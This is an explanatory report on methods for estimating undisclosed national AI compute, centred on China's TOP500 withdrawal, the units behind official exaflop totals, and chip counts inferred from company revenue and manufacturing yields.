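# Methods for estimating undisclosed national AI compute

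## What states stopped reporting and what analysts now estimate

National AI compute is the combined capacity of the AI chips inside a country. An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend line. No treaty obliges a state to report how many it has. When a government publishes no total, or one that outsiders cannot check, analysts estimate it from chip sales in company accounts, customs records, satellite images of data centers, and electricity use.

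The estimates inform export controls and comparisons between countries. They would also matter in an emergency halt, a coordinated order to stop AI chips from running across one or more countries, because nobody could enforce the order on chips they can't find. In China, the best-studied case, laboratories once competed eagerly in the main public record of large computers, then withheld their fastest machines from it for years.

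### The TOP500 list

That record is the TOP500, a ranking of the 500 fastest computers among those whose operators choose to enter. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it began in 1993 as a one-time exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, and its organizers have published a new edition every June and November since. In South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*, co-founder Jack Dongarra said that operators run Linpack, a benchmark he introduced, and submit the results to the project's website. Nobody checks countries for missing machines, so the list includes only those that "happened to submit benchmark results", as The Next Platform (2025), a supercomputing trade publication, put it.

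Linpack measures a computer's speed by timing how long it takes to solve a very large system of linear equations. Solving a system with n unknowns takes roughly (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. The fastest machines on the list now exceed one exaflop/s, a billion billion calculations per second. Interpreting these speeds requires knowing the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Linpack uses 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up in a physical simulation. AI models tolerate 16 bits or fewer, and a chip can do many more calculations per second at that lower precision.

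A TOP500 rank can't stand in for AI capacity, because the ratio of low-precision speed to 64-bit speed varies between systems. TOP500 also runs a mixed-precision benchmark, HPL-MxP, which is closer to AI work. In June 2026, SoftBank's CHIE-4 system ran 24.4 times faster on HPL-MxP than on the 64-bit Linpack benchmark. El Capitan, at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ran 9.2 times faster, and China's LineShine only 3.6 times faster.

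Most of the companies with the largest AI systems do not enter them in the TOP500, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), which named Microsoft, Amazon and Google as builders of huge AI machines. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its Eagle cloud system, which uses Nvidia H100 chips, ranked seventh in June (TOP500, 2026). Reuters also cited 2025 research by Konstantin Pilz and three co-authors, which found that Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. The list therefore never covered all AI compute, even for countries that took part fully.

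### How China's fastest machines left the list

Sources disagree about when China withdrew. insideHPC, a supercomputing news site, gives 2017. Jon Peddie Research (2026), a market research firm, writes that China had submitted no Linpack result since 2019. *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (Tom's Hardware) gives a date of about 2021, and Reuters gives 2023.

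The number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 list rose from 219 to 227 in the six months to November 2019, so China did not stop reporting in 2017. That date probably comes from Sunway TaihuLight, which led the ranking in 2017 and was the last Chinese machine to do so until LineShine in 2026. 2019 also looks too early. In mid-2022 China still had 173 systems on the list, more than any other country, and Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, told the South China Morning Post that some Chinese universities were still sending in data.

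Chinese operators held back their fastest machines from the TOP500 list from 2021, and new entries of any size largely stopped from 2023. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that China added no new machine in June 2023 or November 2024, and TechPowerUp reported the same for June 2024. China's count fell from 134 systems in June 2023 to 104, then 80, then 62 or 63 by the end of 2024, depending on who counted. A country that enters nothing loses places at every edition because the speed needed for 500th place keeps rising, so the decline is not evidence that China was scrapping computers. That threshold rose from 2.662 to 2.857 petaflop/s (thousandths of an exaflop/s) between June and November 2026 alone, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

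The usual explanation is fear of American sanctions. In June 2019, the US Commerce Department added the supercomputer maker Sugon, three related companies and a research institute to its Entity List, which bars American firms from selling them controlled goods without a license (Winston & Strawn, 2019). The Next Platform's *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* reported a source's claim that two Chinese machines had passed one exaflop/s on Linpack in March 2021, which would have made them the first in the world to do so. It noted that the US blacklisted their chip designers and the centers that host China's flagship systems the next month. In Ling's *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, Dongarra speculated that holding the No. 1 spot might provoke the US to restrict technology further. An anonymous Chinese scientist told the South China Morning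 Post in 2022 that research institutions had "indefinitely halted" their reporting because of trade frictions.

This testimony is thin, since it comes from one well-connected American relaying what he gathered from colleagues and one anonymous scientist. Zhou thought it unclear whether there was an order from the top and warned against jumping to conclusions. The Next Platform suggested another motive, that China preferred to leak its lead rather than publish scores that the forthcoming American machine Frontier might narrowly beat. That motive could explain the two missing flagships, but it is a much weaker explanation for the small systems that stopped appearing in 2023, just after the US blacklisted Inspur, a large Chinese manufacturer of such machines. The sanctions explanation accounts for both and is likely right, at least in outline.

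Scientists who used the flagship machines made them known anyway. The larger disclosure concerned OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight at the national supercomputing center in Wuxi. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported simulating a quantum circuit on 107,520 of its processors with 390 cores each, or 41,932,800 cores, sustaining 1.2 exaflop/s in single (32-bit) precision and 4.4 exaflop/s in mixed precision. The paper also gives a peak of 4.7 teraflop/s (trillions of calculations per second) for a pair of core groups. Each processor has three pairs, so it peaks at about 14.1 teraflop/s, and 107,520 of them peak at about 1.5 exaflop/s. Five years later, *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of reactor steel, gave the same figure as OceanLight's 64-bit peak. Another paper, covered in Slashdot's *How China Built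 an Exascale Supercomputer Out of Old 14nm Tech*, described an AI model called BaGuaLu running on more than 37 million of the machine's cores.

This method can be much less precise, as it is for Tianhe-3, the other flagship. Han and colleagues credit it with more than 110,000 nodes, a processor of up to 11.5 teraflop/s in each, and a peak of 1.6 exaflop/s. But 110,000 such processors would reach only 1.27 exaflop/s, and the stated peak would need about 139,000. David Kahaner, who runs the Asian Technology Information Program, had earlier put the peak at 1.7 exaflop/s, according to Data Center Dynamics. Published guesses for Tianhe Xingyi, a related machine in Guangzhou, differ by a factor of ten. The Next Platform reported a rumor of 2.05 exaflop/s, while Data Center Dynamics described a system with about twice the performance of Tianhe-2, whose peak is around 0.1 exaflop/s.

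A Chinese computing society also publishes a domestic ranking, the Top 100. Data Center Dynamics found none of the known exascale machines in the 2024 edition. The top system, at 488 petaflop/s on Linpack, is unnamed and located at an unspecified "supercomputing center". The list attributes the second and third systems only to "a network company".

The leading system's entry is anonymous, but its core count suggests which processor it uses. It has 15,974,400 cores, exactly 40,960 times the 390 in an OceanLight processor, so it is probably smaller than OceanLight but built from the same chip. insideHPC reports a peak of 620 petaflop/s, about 7% above what 40,960 processors would reach at OceanLight's rate. A slightly faster clock would explain the difference. The entry gives no clue to the machine's location.

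### LineShine and the lists of 2026

In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the list for the first time, in first place. It reached 2.198 exaflop/s on Linpack, about 80% of its theoretical peak, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan. It has no GPUs, runs on the LX2, a Chinese general-purpose processor with 304 cores, and draws about 42.2 megawatts. On the mixed-precision test it came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7.

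Outsiders can check this disclosure with arithmetic. At 304 cores per processor, LineShine's 13,789,440 cores amount to 45,360 processors. Tom's Hardware reports a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflop/s for each processor, which gives a total of 2.735 exaflop/s, the same peak that TOP500 lists. The same arithmetic reveals a mistake in Tom's Hardware's account of the June list, which gives 20,480 nodes with two processors each. Those 40,960 processors could reach only 2.47 exaflop/s.

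Observers have offered several readings of why LineShine's operators submitted it now. Addison Snell, who heads the research firm Intersect360, told Reuters he was surprised that the owners wanted recognition, though not by the machine's speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thought China wanted to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Tom's Hardware added that because the design is all Chinese, Washington has no foreign parts to cut off. On any of these readings, the operators disclosed LineShine because doing so was safe and flattering, neither of which would be true for a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips.

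LineShine kept first place on the November 2026 list, the top ten did not change, and no other large Chinese system appeared (TOP500, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported 18 Chinese systems, the seventh-highest count among countries and regions, compared with 163 American ones. ServerNews noted one minor novelty, a China Telecom cloud system that combines processors from Hygon with accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese firms.

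OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are still missing from the list. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) called the top five "the only publicly verified exascale computers in the world", a description that doesn't rule out unverified ones. Full reporting by every Chinese supercomputing center would produce a good list of scientific machines, but it would not make the AI chips in the data centers of Chinese internet and cloud companies any easier to see.

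### Four questions about a country's chips

An estimate of national AI compute can answer any of four questions: how many AI chips are in the country, where they are, who controls them, and whether they are running. Readers often confuse the answers. The Chinese supercomputers show how much the answers can differ.

| Machine | How many processors | Where | Who controls it | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
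| LineShine | 45,360 | Shenzhen | National Supercomputing Center | Yes, during the 2026 benchmark |
| OceanLight | 107,520 | Wuxi | National Supercomputing Center | Yes, when scientists used it for their papers |
| Leader of the 2024 Top 100 | Probably 40,960 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The first question is about the national total, which is all AI compute physically inside a country, whoever owns or uses it. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia therefore count toward Malaysia's total. The second question is about the located share, which is the part of the total that analysts can tie to a known site.

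Most published estimates cover how much compute a country has rather than where it is, because the available data are mainly about quantities. A chip maker's accounts show how many units it sold, and customs records show shipments crossing a border, but neither shows which building the chips ended up in. This may be enough for export policy, since officials want to know roughly how much capacity a rival has.

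A government can order the companies it regulates to switch off their chips without knowing every site, but inspectors and foreign governments need to know where the chips are to check that the companies obeyed. Owners who bought their chips illegally would have every reason to ignore the order, and their sites are the least likely to be known. The government also needs to know who controls the chips, so that the order reaches someone who can carry it out. The answer to the fourth question determines whether the halt has worked.

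A better estimate of the total does not fix this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000,000 units of AI compute, give or take 200,000, and that analysts have located 600,000. The unlocated remainder is between 200,000 and 600,000, so a 20% uncertainty in the total becomes a 50% uncertainty in the part that a halt would miss. Halving the error in the total would narrow the range to between 300,000 and 500,000, but it would not locate any more chips.

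### Units and intervals

Chips differ too much for a plain count to be useful, so analysts convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) takes as its yardstick the H100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022 with a peak of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second:

H100e = peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

LineShine, for example, has 45,360 LX2 processors. Tom's Hardware lists the LX2's peak as 960 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the whole system's peak is 4.35 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's peak 8-bit rate gives about 22,000 H100e.

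The answer depends heavily on the choice of 8-bit precision. At 16 bits, the LX2 performs 240 trillion operations per second and the H100 about 989 trillion, so the same machine would equal 11,000 H100s. At 64 bits, where the H100 peaks at about 67 trillion, it would equal nearly 41,000. The first difficulty with official national totals is that an exaflop figure with no stated precision is ambiguous by at least this much. The unit also leaves out memory and the links between chips, and it measures peak speed, which no real workload reaches. A count of AI chip sales would miss LineShine because the LX2 is a general-purpose processor with AI functions added, and for the same reason LineShine arguably should be left out of an AI total.

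Analysts also have to distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is what a country has on a given date, and a flow is what arrives or leaves over a period. Comparing one country's yearly purchases with another's accumulated total can easily be badly misleading. Sales and customs figures are flows. To turn them into a stock, analysts start with an earlier stock, add the chips that arrived, and subtract those that broke, were retired or left the country. A country that began the year with 400,000 H100e, received 250,000 and retired 30,000 ends it with 620,000. Satellite images and power readings are closer to measures of a stock.

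IT power is the electricity the computers draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data center's total power divided by its IT power. If LineShine's 42.2 megawatts is all IT power and its building has a PUE of 1.3 (an assumed value), the whole site draws about 55 megawatts. An analyst who estimates total power from a power line or a row of cooling units has to divide by the PUE to get IT power. Skipping that step overstates the number of chips, in this case by 30%.

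Careful estimates come with a range, commonly a 90% interval. "500,000 H100e, 90% interval 350,000 to 750,000" means that the analyst sees a 90% chance that the true figure is between 350,000 and 750,000, usually with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Values near the central figure are more likely than values near the ends. This range extends further above the central figure than below it, as often happens when an estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 90% of such intervals will contain the true figure, but readers can rarely check this for undisclosed compute because the true figures seldom become public.

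An uncertainty interval reflects only the sources of uncertainty its author included. If a model of a country's chips leaves out smuggling, its interval covers only legally acquired chips. The interval may be narrow and correct for those chips while the national total lies well outside it.

The interval for a sum depends on whether the errors in the individual estimates are related, so adding the ends of the intervals does not always work. Suppose two groups of chips are each estimated at 100,000, with an interval from 80,000 to 120,000. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the interval for the sum is about 172,000 to 228,000. If both estimates rest on the same doubtful assumption, such as a guess about chips per server, the errors move together and the interval is 160,000 to 240,000.

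## Interpreting official national totals

China's government kept publishing national computing totals even as the country's supercomputing centers did not disclose their best machines. Every few months the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announces a figure for "intelligent computing power", its term for the capacity of AI chips. The announcements are usually a sentence or two long, so outsiders have to work out which machines the ministry counted and how it measured them.

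### The ministry's figures since mid-2025

Vice-minister Xiong Jijun gave the mid-2025 figure, 788 EFLOPS, in a speech on August 23, 2025. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) reported it without stating the numerical precision, and Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) later labeled it 16-bit. On April 21, 2026, another vice-minister, Zhang Yunming, announced 1,882 EFLOPS for the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Three weeks later, a ministry release carried in China News Service's *工信部:一季度我国数字产业收入9.5万亿元 同比增长12.9%* (2026) specified that this figure was "FP16", meaning 16-bit.

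Officials have published two other figures at 16 bits. The National Data Administration, a separate agency, put the end-2025 total at 1,590 EFLOPS, according to Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026). Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) reports a total of 2,185 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026, up 177% on the year. That is 2.77 times the mid-2025 figure of 788, so officials evidently count the mid-2025 figure in the same 16-bit series.

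The ministry does not explain in these announcements how it gets its totals, but a national census of computing facilities in 2025 shows what data it can use. In *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told companies to report every site in the city that was built, under construction or planned as of March 31, 2025. For each site, they had to give the capacity, the number of chips, the proportion of chips made in China and the proportion of racks filled. The commission warned companies against false entries and forbade them to disclose the data to anyone else. The Chinese government therefore holds much of the site-level information that foreign analysts lack, at least for the sites that companies declared.

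### Converting exaflops into chips

To convert an official total into chips, an analyst has to establish its precision, separate AI chips from ordinary servers, separate installed machines from planned ones, and check for double counting. If the 1,882 EFLOPS are dense 16-bit performance from AI chips alone, the conversion is one division by the H100's 16-bit peak of 0.989 petaflop/s:

1,882 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.989 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.90 million H100s

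"Dense" means the chip performs every calculation. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros, and a company filling in a form from a sales brochure could easily enter the higher figure. The result is also about 1.9 million H100e, the 8-bit unit, if the chips double their speed at 8 bits as the H100 does. Other interpretations of the same official number give very different results.

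| Reading of the 1,882 EFLOPS | H100 speed to divide by | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit, AI chips only | 0.989 petaflop/s | 1.90 million |
| 8-bit, or 16-bit with zeros skipped | 1.979 petaflop/s | 0.95 million |
| 32-bit | 0.067 petaflop/s | 28 million |
| Dense 16-bit, all computers, 32% of it AI | 0.989 petaflop/s | 0.61 million |

The 32-bit reading is probably right for older Chinese totals, though it is not credible here. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) gave 280 EFLOPS for all computing at the end of 2024, of which 90 was for AI (the 32% in the table). The ministry's AI figure for the first quarter of 2025 was 748 EFLOPS. A country's stock of chips can't grow eightfold in three months, so the unit must have changed. Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) reports that organizers of the August 2025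 conference where Xiong spoke said total computing power was growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, the old total would have reached roughly 320 EFLOPS by mid-2025, less than half of the new figure for AI alone.

*名词解释*, the Beijing government's official glossary, suggests that the old unit was 32-bit exaflop/s. It equates one EFLOPS with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, which together reach about 1 exaflop/s at 32 bits but only about 0.5 at 64 bits. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit figures would multiply the AI total by about 15 if every chip were an H100 and by about 8 if every chip were a V100, an Nvidia model from 2017. The jump from 90 to 748 is a factor of 8.3, close to the V100 figure.

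A sales-based estimate supports this explanation. *中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告* (2025), by the market research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, multiplied IDC's server sales data by the 16-bit speed of the AI cards in the servers. The result was 725 EFLOPS for 2024, close to the ministry's 748 a few months later.

It is harder to tell which chips the national figure counts. The glossary defines an intelligent computing center by its use of GPUs, FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) and similar processors, so the figure could include old and small cards of little use for training large models. The number of physical chips could also be far higher than 1.9 million. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, peaks at 148 teraflop/s at 16 bits, and it would take 12.7 million of them to reach 1,882 EFLOPS. The official categories are also unstable. A paper by a research academy under the ministry,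 translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET, put AI's share of Chinese computing power above 40% in 2020. By the end of 2024 the official share was 32%, even though companies had been buying AI chips in the intervening years.

The ministry's wording leaves some doubt about whether all the capacity is installed. The May 2026 release describes 14.45 million standard data center racks as "in use" but gives the AI figure in a separate clause without those words. The ministry also publishes a utilization rate, which was 71.4% in June 2026. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) described it as the rate for "computing facilities". CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) more precisely called it a rack utilization rate, which the Beijing glossary defines as racks in use divided by all racks, so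 it does not measure how busy the chips are. Multiplying the AI total by 71.4% would be justified only with evidence that the ministry counted chips for the empty racks.

Double counting can happen between companies or between provinces. The Shanghai notice went to telecom operators, data center companies and cloud companies, so a landlord and a tenant could both report the same servers. Haibao News' *Shandong's Intelligent Computing Power Industry Exceeded 70 Billion Yuan* (2025) credited Shandong with an Inspur project that has about 10 EFLOPS across the eight national computing hubs. None of those hubs is in Shandong, and the provinces that host the machines can claim them too. To correct for double counting, an analyst can list each site once, by address, and compare the sum with what provinces and operators report. The ministry could do this with its census returns, but outsiders can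 list only publicized sites.

### Press comparisons with the TOP500

The Star ran a South China Morning Post story on the April announcement under the headline *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The "current estimates" were China's entries in the TOP500. Dividing 1,882 exaflop/s by 6,000 gives 0.31 exaflop/s, which is probably the combined speed of all the Chinese machines then listed, since the fastest was below 0.1.

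The story acknowledged that the ministry's figure and the TOP500 figure "are not directly comparable". The ministry's figure is a theoretical 16-bit peak for AI chips across the country, while the TOP500 figure is a measured 64-bit speed for a few volunteered machines. LineShine, added to the TOP500 two months later at 2.2 exaflop/s, would have cut the ratio between the two figures from 6,000 to about 750 with no change in the country's AI chips.

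The story added that 1,882 exaflop/s would shrink to roughly 120 to 230 by the TOP500's standard. It named no expert and gave no method, but the range corresponds to dividing by 16 and by 8. Sixteen is the ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit peak speed on Nvidia's A100, and the H100's ratio is about 15. Eight matches the V100's ratio of 16-bit to 32-bit speed, which would be the wrong comparison for a 64-bit list. Some AI chips have very little 64-bit capacity. The H20 peaks at about 1 teraflop/s, so if the reported total came only from H20s, its 64-bit equivalent would be 13 exaflop/s. The adjusted range is also still a theoretical peak for thousands of separate machines, which no one could run as a single Linpack test.

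### The jump in late 2025

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the official total grew by 1,094 EFLOPS, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, but the growth was very uneven.

| End of | Official total (EFLOPS) | Average growth per quarter since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | |
| June 2025 | 788 | 40 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 401 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |

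Growth in the reported total sped up tenfold in the second half of 2025 and then slowed by about 25%. A surge in chip deliveries could produce that pattern. Wider coverage could too, if the ministry began adding sites found in the 2025 census, and the timing fits. If capacity had grown by 300 EFLOPS a quarter in late 2025, as it did in 2026, it would have ended the year at about 1,390 EFLOPS, 200 below the reported total. At the pace of early 2025, the gap would be about 720 EFLOPS.

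IDC's forecast supports the same conclusion. In early 2025 it projected 1,037 EFLOPS for that year, 1,460 for 2026 and 2,020 for 2027. The ministry's mid-2025 figure was slightly below that path, but its end-2025 figure was 53% above it, and by June 2026 the official total had passed IDC's forecast for 2027. Forecasts can miss booms, though, and IDC had just raised its expected annual growth rate from 33.9% to 46.2%.

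Data center space would not have prevented growth on this scale. The number of racks in use rose from 10.85 million to 14.45 million over the same nine months. Chinese statistics define a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so the new racks could supply about 9 gigawatts. Servers holding 1.1 million H100s would need around 1.4 gigawatts, and even chips a third as efficient would fit within the new capacity. Real expansion and a wider count probably both contributed, but the published figures don't show how much each did. Without separate evidence on chip supply, the 139% increase is not a reliable growth rate for Chinese AI.

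### Announced, unfinished and idle centers

Strider, an American intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit, instead added up individual sites. Their report, *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), is often cited for "over 250 centers" and "over 750 EFLOPS", but those numbers come from different counts. The 250 was a Chinese analyst's tally of centers started or finished by mid-2024. Strider itself identified 207, of which 106 were operational and 101 only announced. It found capacity figures for 94 of the operational centers, totaling about 350 EFLOPS, and for 74 of the announced ones, totaling about 395.

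The 750 EFLOPS total is best read as planned capacity. For projects built in phases, Strider used the maximum planned capacity, and it classed a center as operational once any part had opened. Some of the 350 "operational" EFLOPS therefore did not exist yet, and Strider expected many sites to take five to ten years to fill. Strider could not establish the numerical precision for each site, and its search also included supercomputing centers. Two of the 207 sites are in Indonesia and the Philippines.

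Strider and SCSP concluded that China would far exceed its 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS for AI. That target dates from 2023 and belongs to the older series, so much of the apparent overshoot comes from the change of unit. They discussed this problem but assumed that 16-bit figures are only about twice 32-bit ones, a ratio that is far too low for modern AI chips. The survey is most useful as a rough indication of how much of the national total has been located. Even at face value, its operational sites account for less than half of the 788 EFLOPS that the ministry reported for mid-2025.

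Some finished centers have little work. CAICT, the ministry's research academy, found in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that workloads varied widely between centers, and singled out those built by local governments and state investment platforms as needing improvement. IDC noted that some centers were less busy than planned, and that companies that gave up training their own models might have capacity to spare. Neither source estimated idle capacity nationally. Idle chips still belong in the national total, and a halt would have to cover them because their owners could switch them on at any time. Unbuilt centers should be left out of both the total and the halt.

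### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The ministry sets targets for AI compute and reports progress toward them. Its five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, which requires growth of 44% a year. Local officials also have reason to report large numbers because Beijing encourages them to build ahead of demand. Tao reports that some provinces cover up to half the electricity bill of large centers that use Chinese chips.

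The same policy gives some companies a reason to hide chips. According to Tao, new guidelines require any data center with government support to use only domestic chips, and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way. A company with foreign chips in such a center, or with smuggled chips anywhere, would take a risk by listing them on a census form that asks what proportion of its chips are Chinese. The census may also omit military sites. Fear of American sanctions seems to matter less here than it did for the TOP500, probably because a national total doesn't identify any site or supplier that the United States could blacklist.

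On balance, the official figure probably overstates how much declared capacity is installed and usable, because almost everyone who supplies data is under pressure to report growth, while only some companies have chips to hide. In an emergency halt, overreporting does not make up for hidden chips, because an inflated entry for a half-built center in Gansu does not help inspectors find an undeclared cluster elsewhere.

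Even the Chinese government did not directly observe all the declared capacity in early 2026. CGTN (2026) reported that more than 80% of the March total was in the eight national hubs, and that a national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million of the 1.88 million petaflop/s. The remaining 27% equals about half a million H100s. In September the ministry announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). This gap may therefore have narrowed for the government, but not for outside observers.

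## Counting chips from company accounts and factory output

China's official totals depend on what data center owners declare. Analysts can get an independent figure by counting the chips that companies sell or make. They can estimate Nvidia's unit sales from the revenue in its accounts. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, doesn't publish enough for that, so analysts estimate its output from its supplies of silicon and memory.

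### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, maintains a public database of AI chip sales. Nvidia rarely discloses how many chips it has sold, but every quarter it reports its data center revenue and separates "compute" from networking equipment. Epoch AI starts with the compute revenue and removes 1–5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, mostly using executives' comments on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price:

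units of a model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of hardware revenue ÷ average price

For example, Nvidia (2025) reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* splits this into $43.03 billion for compute and $8.19 billion for networking. If 97% of the compute revenue was hardware, chips and servers brought in $41.7 billion. BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* reports that Nvidia's older Hopper generation earned about $2 billion and the China-market H20 about $50 million. It also reports that the GB300 made up two-thirds of revenue from the newer Blackwell generation. The table counts the rest of the Blackwell revenue as GB200 sales, which is an assumption. The prices are Epoch AI's ranges, and the last column uses the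 geometric mean of each range.

| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | $26.5 billion | $38,000–49,000 | 613,000 |
| GB200 | $13.2 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 355,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $2.0 billion | $22,000–30,000 | 78,000 |
| H20 | $0.05 billion | $10,000–13,000 | 4,000 |
| All | $41.7 billion | | 1.05 million |

A Blackwell chip has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s, so the quarter's sales equal roughly 2.5 million H100e. The count would be 1.19 million chips if every price were at the bottom of its range and 0.93 million if every price were at the top. Epoch AI instead runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it draws the uncertain inputs at random many times, and reports the spread of results.

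Chip prices are the least certain input. They come from press reports and analysts, whose estimates for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip, so Epoch AI widened its price ranges.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. These figures allow a rough test of Epoch AI's model, which estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% above Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below it. Huang gave round numbers, so rounding may explain part of the gap.

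Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon, which doesn't report revenue for its own chips, was less accurate. Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based largely on evidence about two big data centers, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

Analysts can also check chip counts by comparing the parts those chips would need with what the industry produced. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a database that converts chip counts into the wafers, packaging and memory needed to make them. The database covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, but no Chinese designers.

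### Who bought the chips, and where they are

Nvidia's sales by country are a poor guide to where its chips end up, because many direct customers build servers for others. Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its database of chip owners that customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's revenue in a recent year. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center sales to those customers were for end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24% could be in Taiwan or elsewhere, including China, so counting all of these data center sales as Taiwan's compute would overstate it at least fourfold.

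Epoch AI assigns chips to their final owners. Nvidia has said that about half its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle.

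These buyers also pay less per chip. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half and d between 5% and 10%, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. In the example quarter, Microsoft's 21% share of the 1.05 million chips would be 220,000, or about 230,000 after the adjustment. Epoch AI can't fully break down roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute by owner. Many of these owners are smaller cloud companies.

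Chinese purchases are easier to isolate because Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to comply with US export rules for China. Epoch AI counts all of these chips as sold to Chinese customers. This is slightly inaccurate, because a customer outside China bought about $500 million of H20s in one quarter. China received only about 4,000 chips in the example quarter by this count, which excludes smuggled chips because they are ordinary models that Nvidia sold to someone in another country.

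Knowing who owns a chip still does not show where it is. Oracle, an American company, has a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that serves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's database counts such chips as Oracle's.

Timing adds a smaller error. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to the server maker, and the chips may not be running in a data center until weeks or months later. For CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, Epoch AI assumed a delay of one quarter in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. Counting sales therefore overstates the number of working chips, and the gap widens when sales are growing fast.

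### Chinese chips and the scarcest part

The Chinese designer Cambricon does publish unit counts, and reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centers, leaving roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s. At about 0.26 H100 equivalents each, they total about 29,000 H100 equivalents.

To count Huawei's Ascend chips, analysts have to follow the manufacturing steps. A factory prints many dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, on each wafer, and some have defects. A packaging plant then joins the good dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and some of those assemblies fail too. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, needs two dies of about 665 square millimeters and eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks.

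A standard 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size. The share that works falls exponentially with die area, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a report on Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137-square-millimeter phone chips worked, only 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would. Huawei's actual yields are not public, but at the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, or 14 per wafer. The newer Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters each, and the same calculation gives about 50 working dies per wafer.

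Dies and memory can't replace each other, so whichever runs out first sets the limit:

chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

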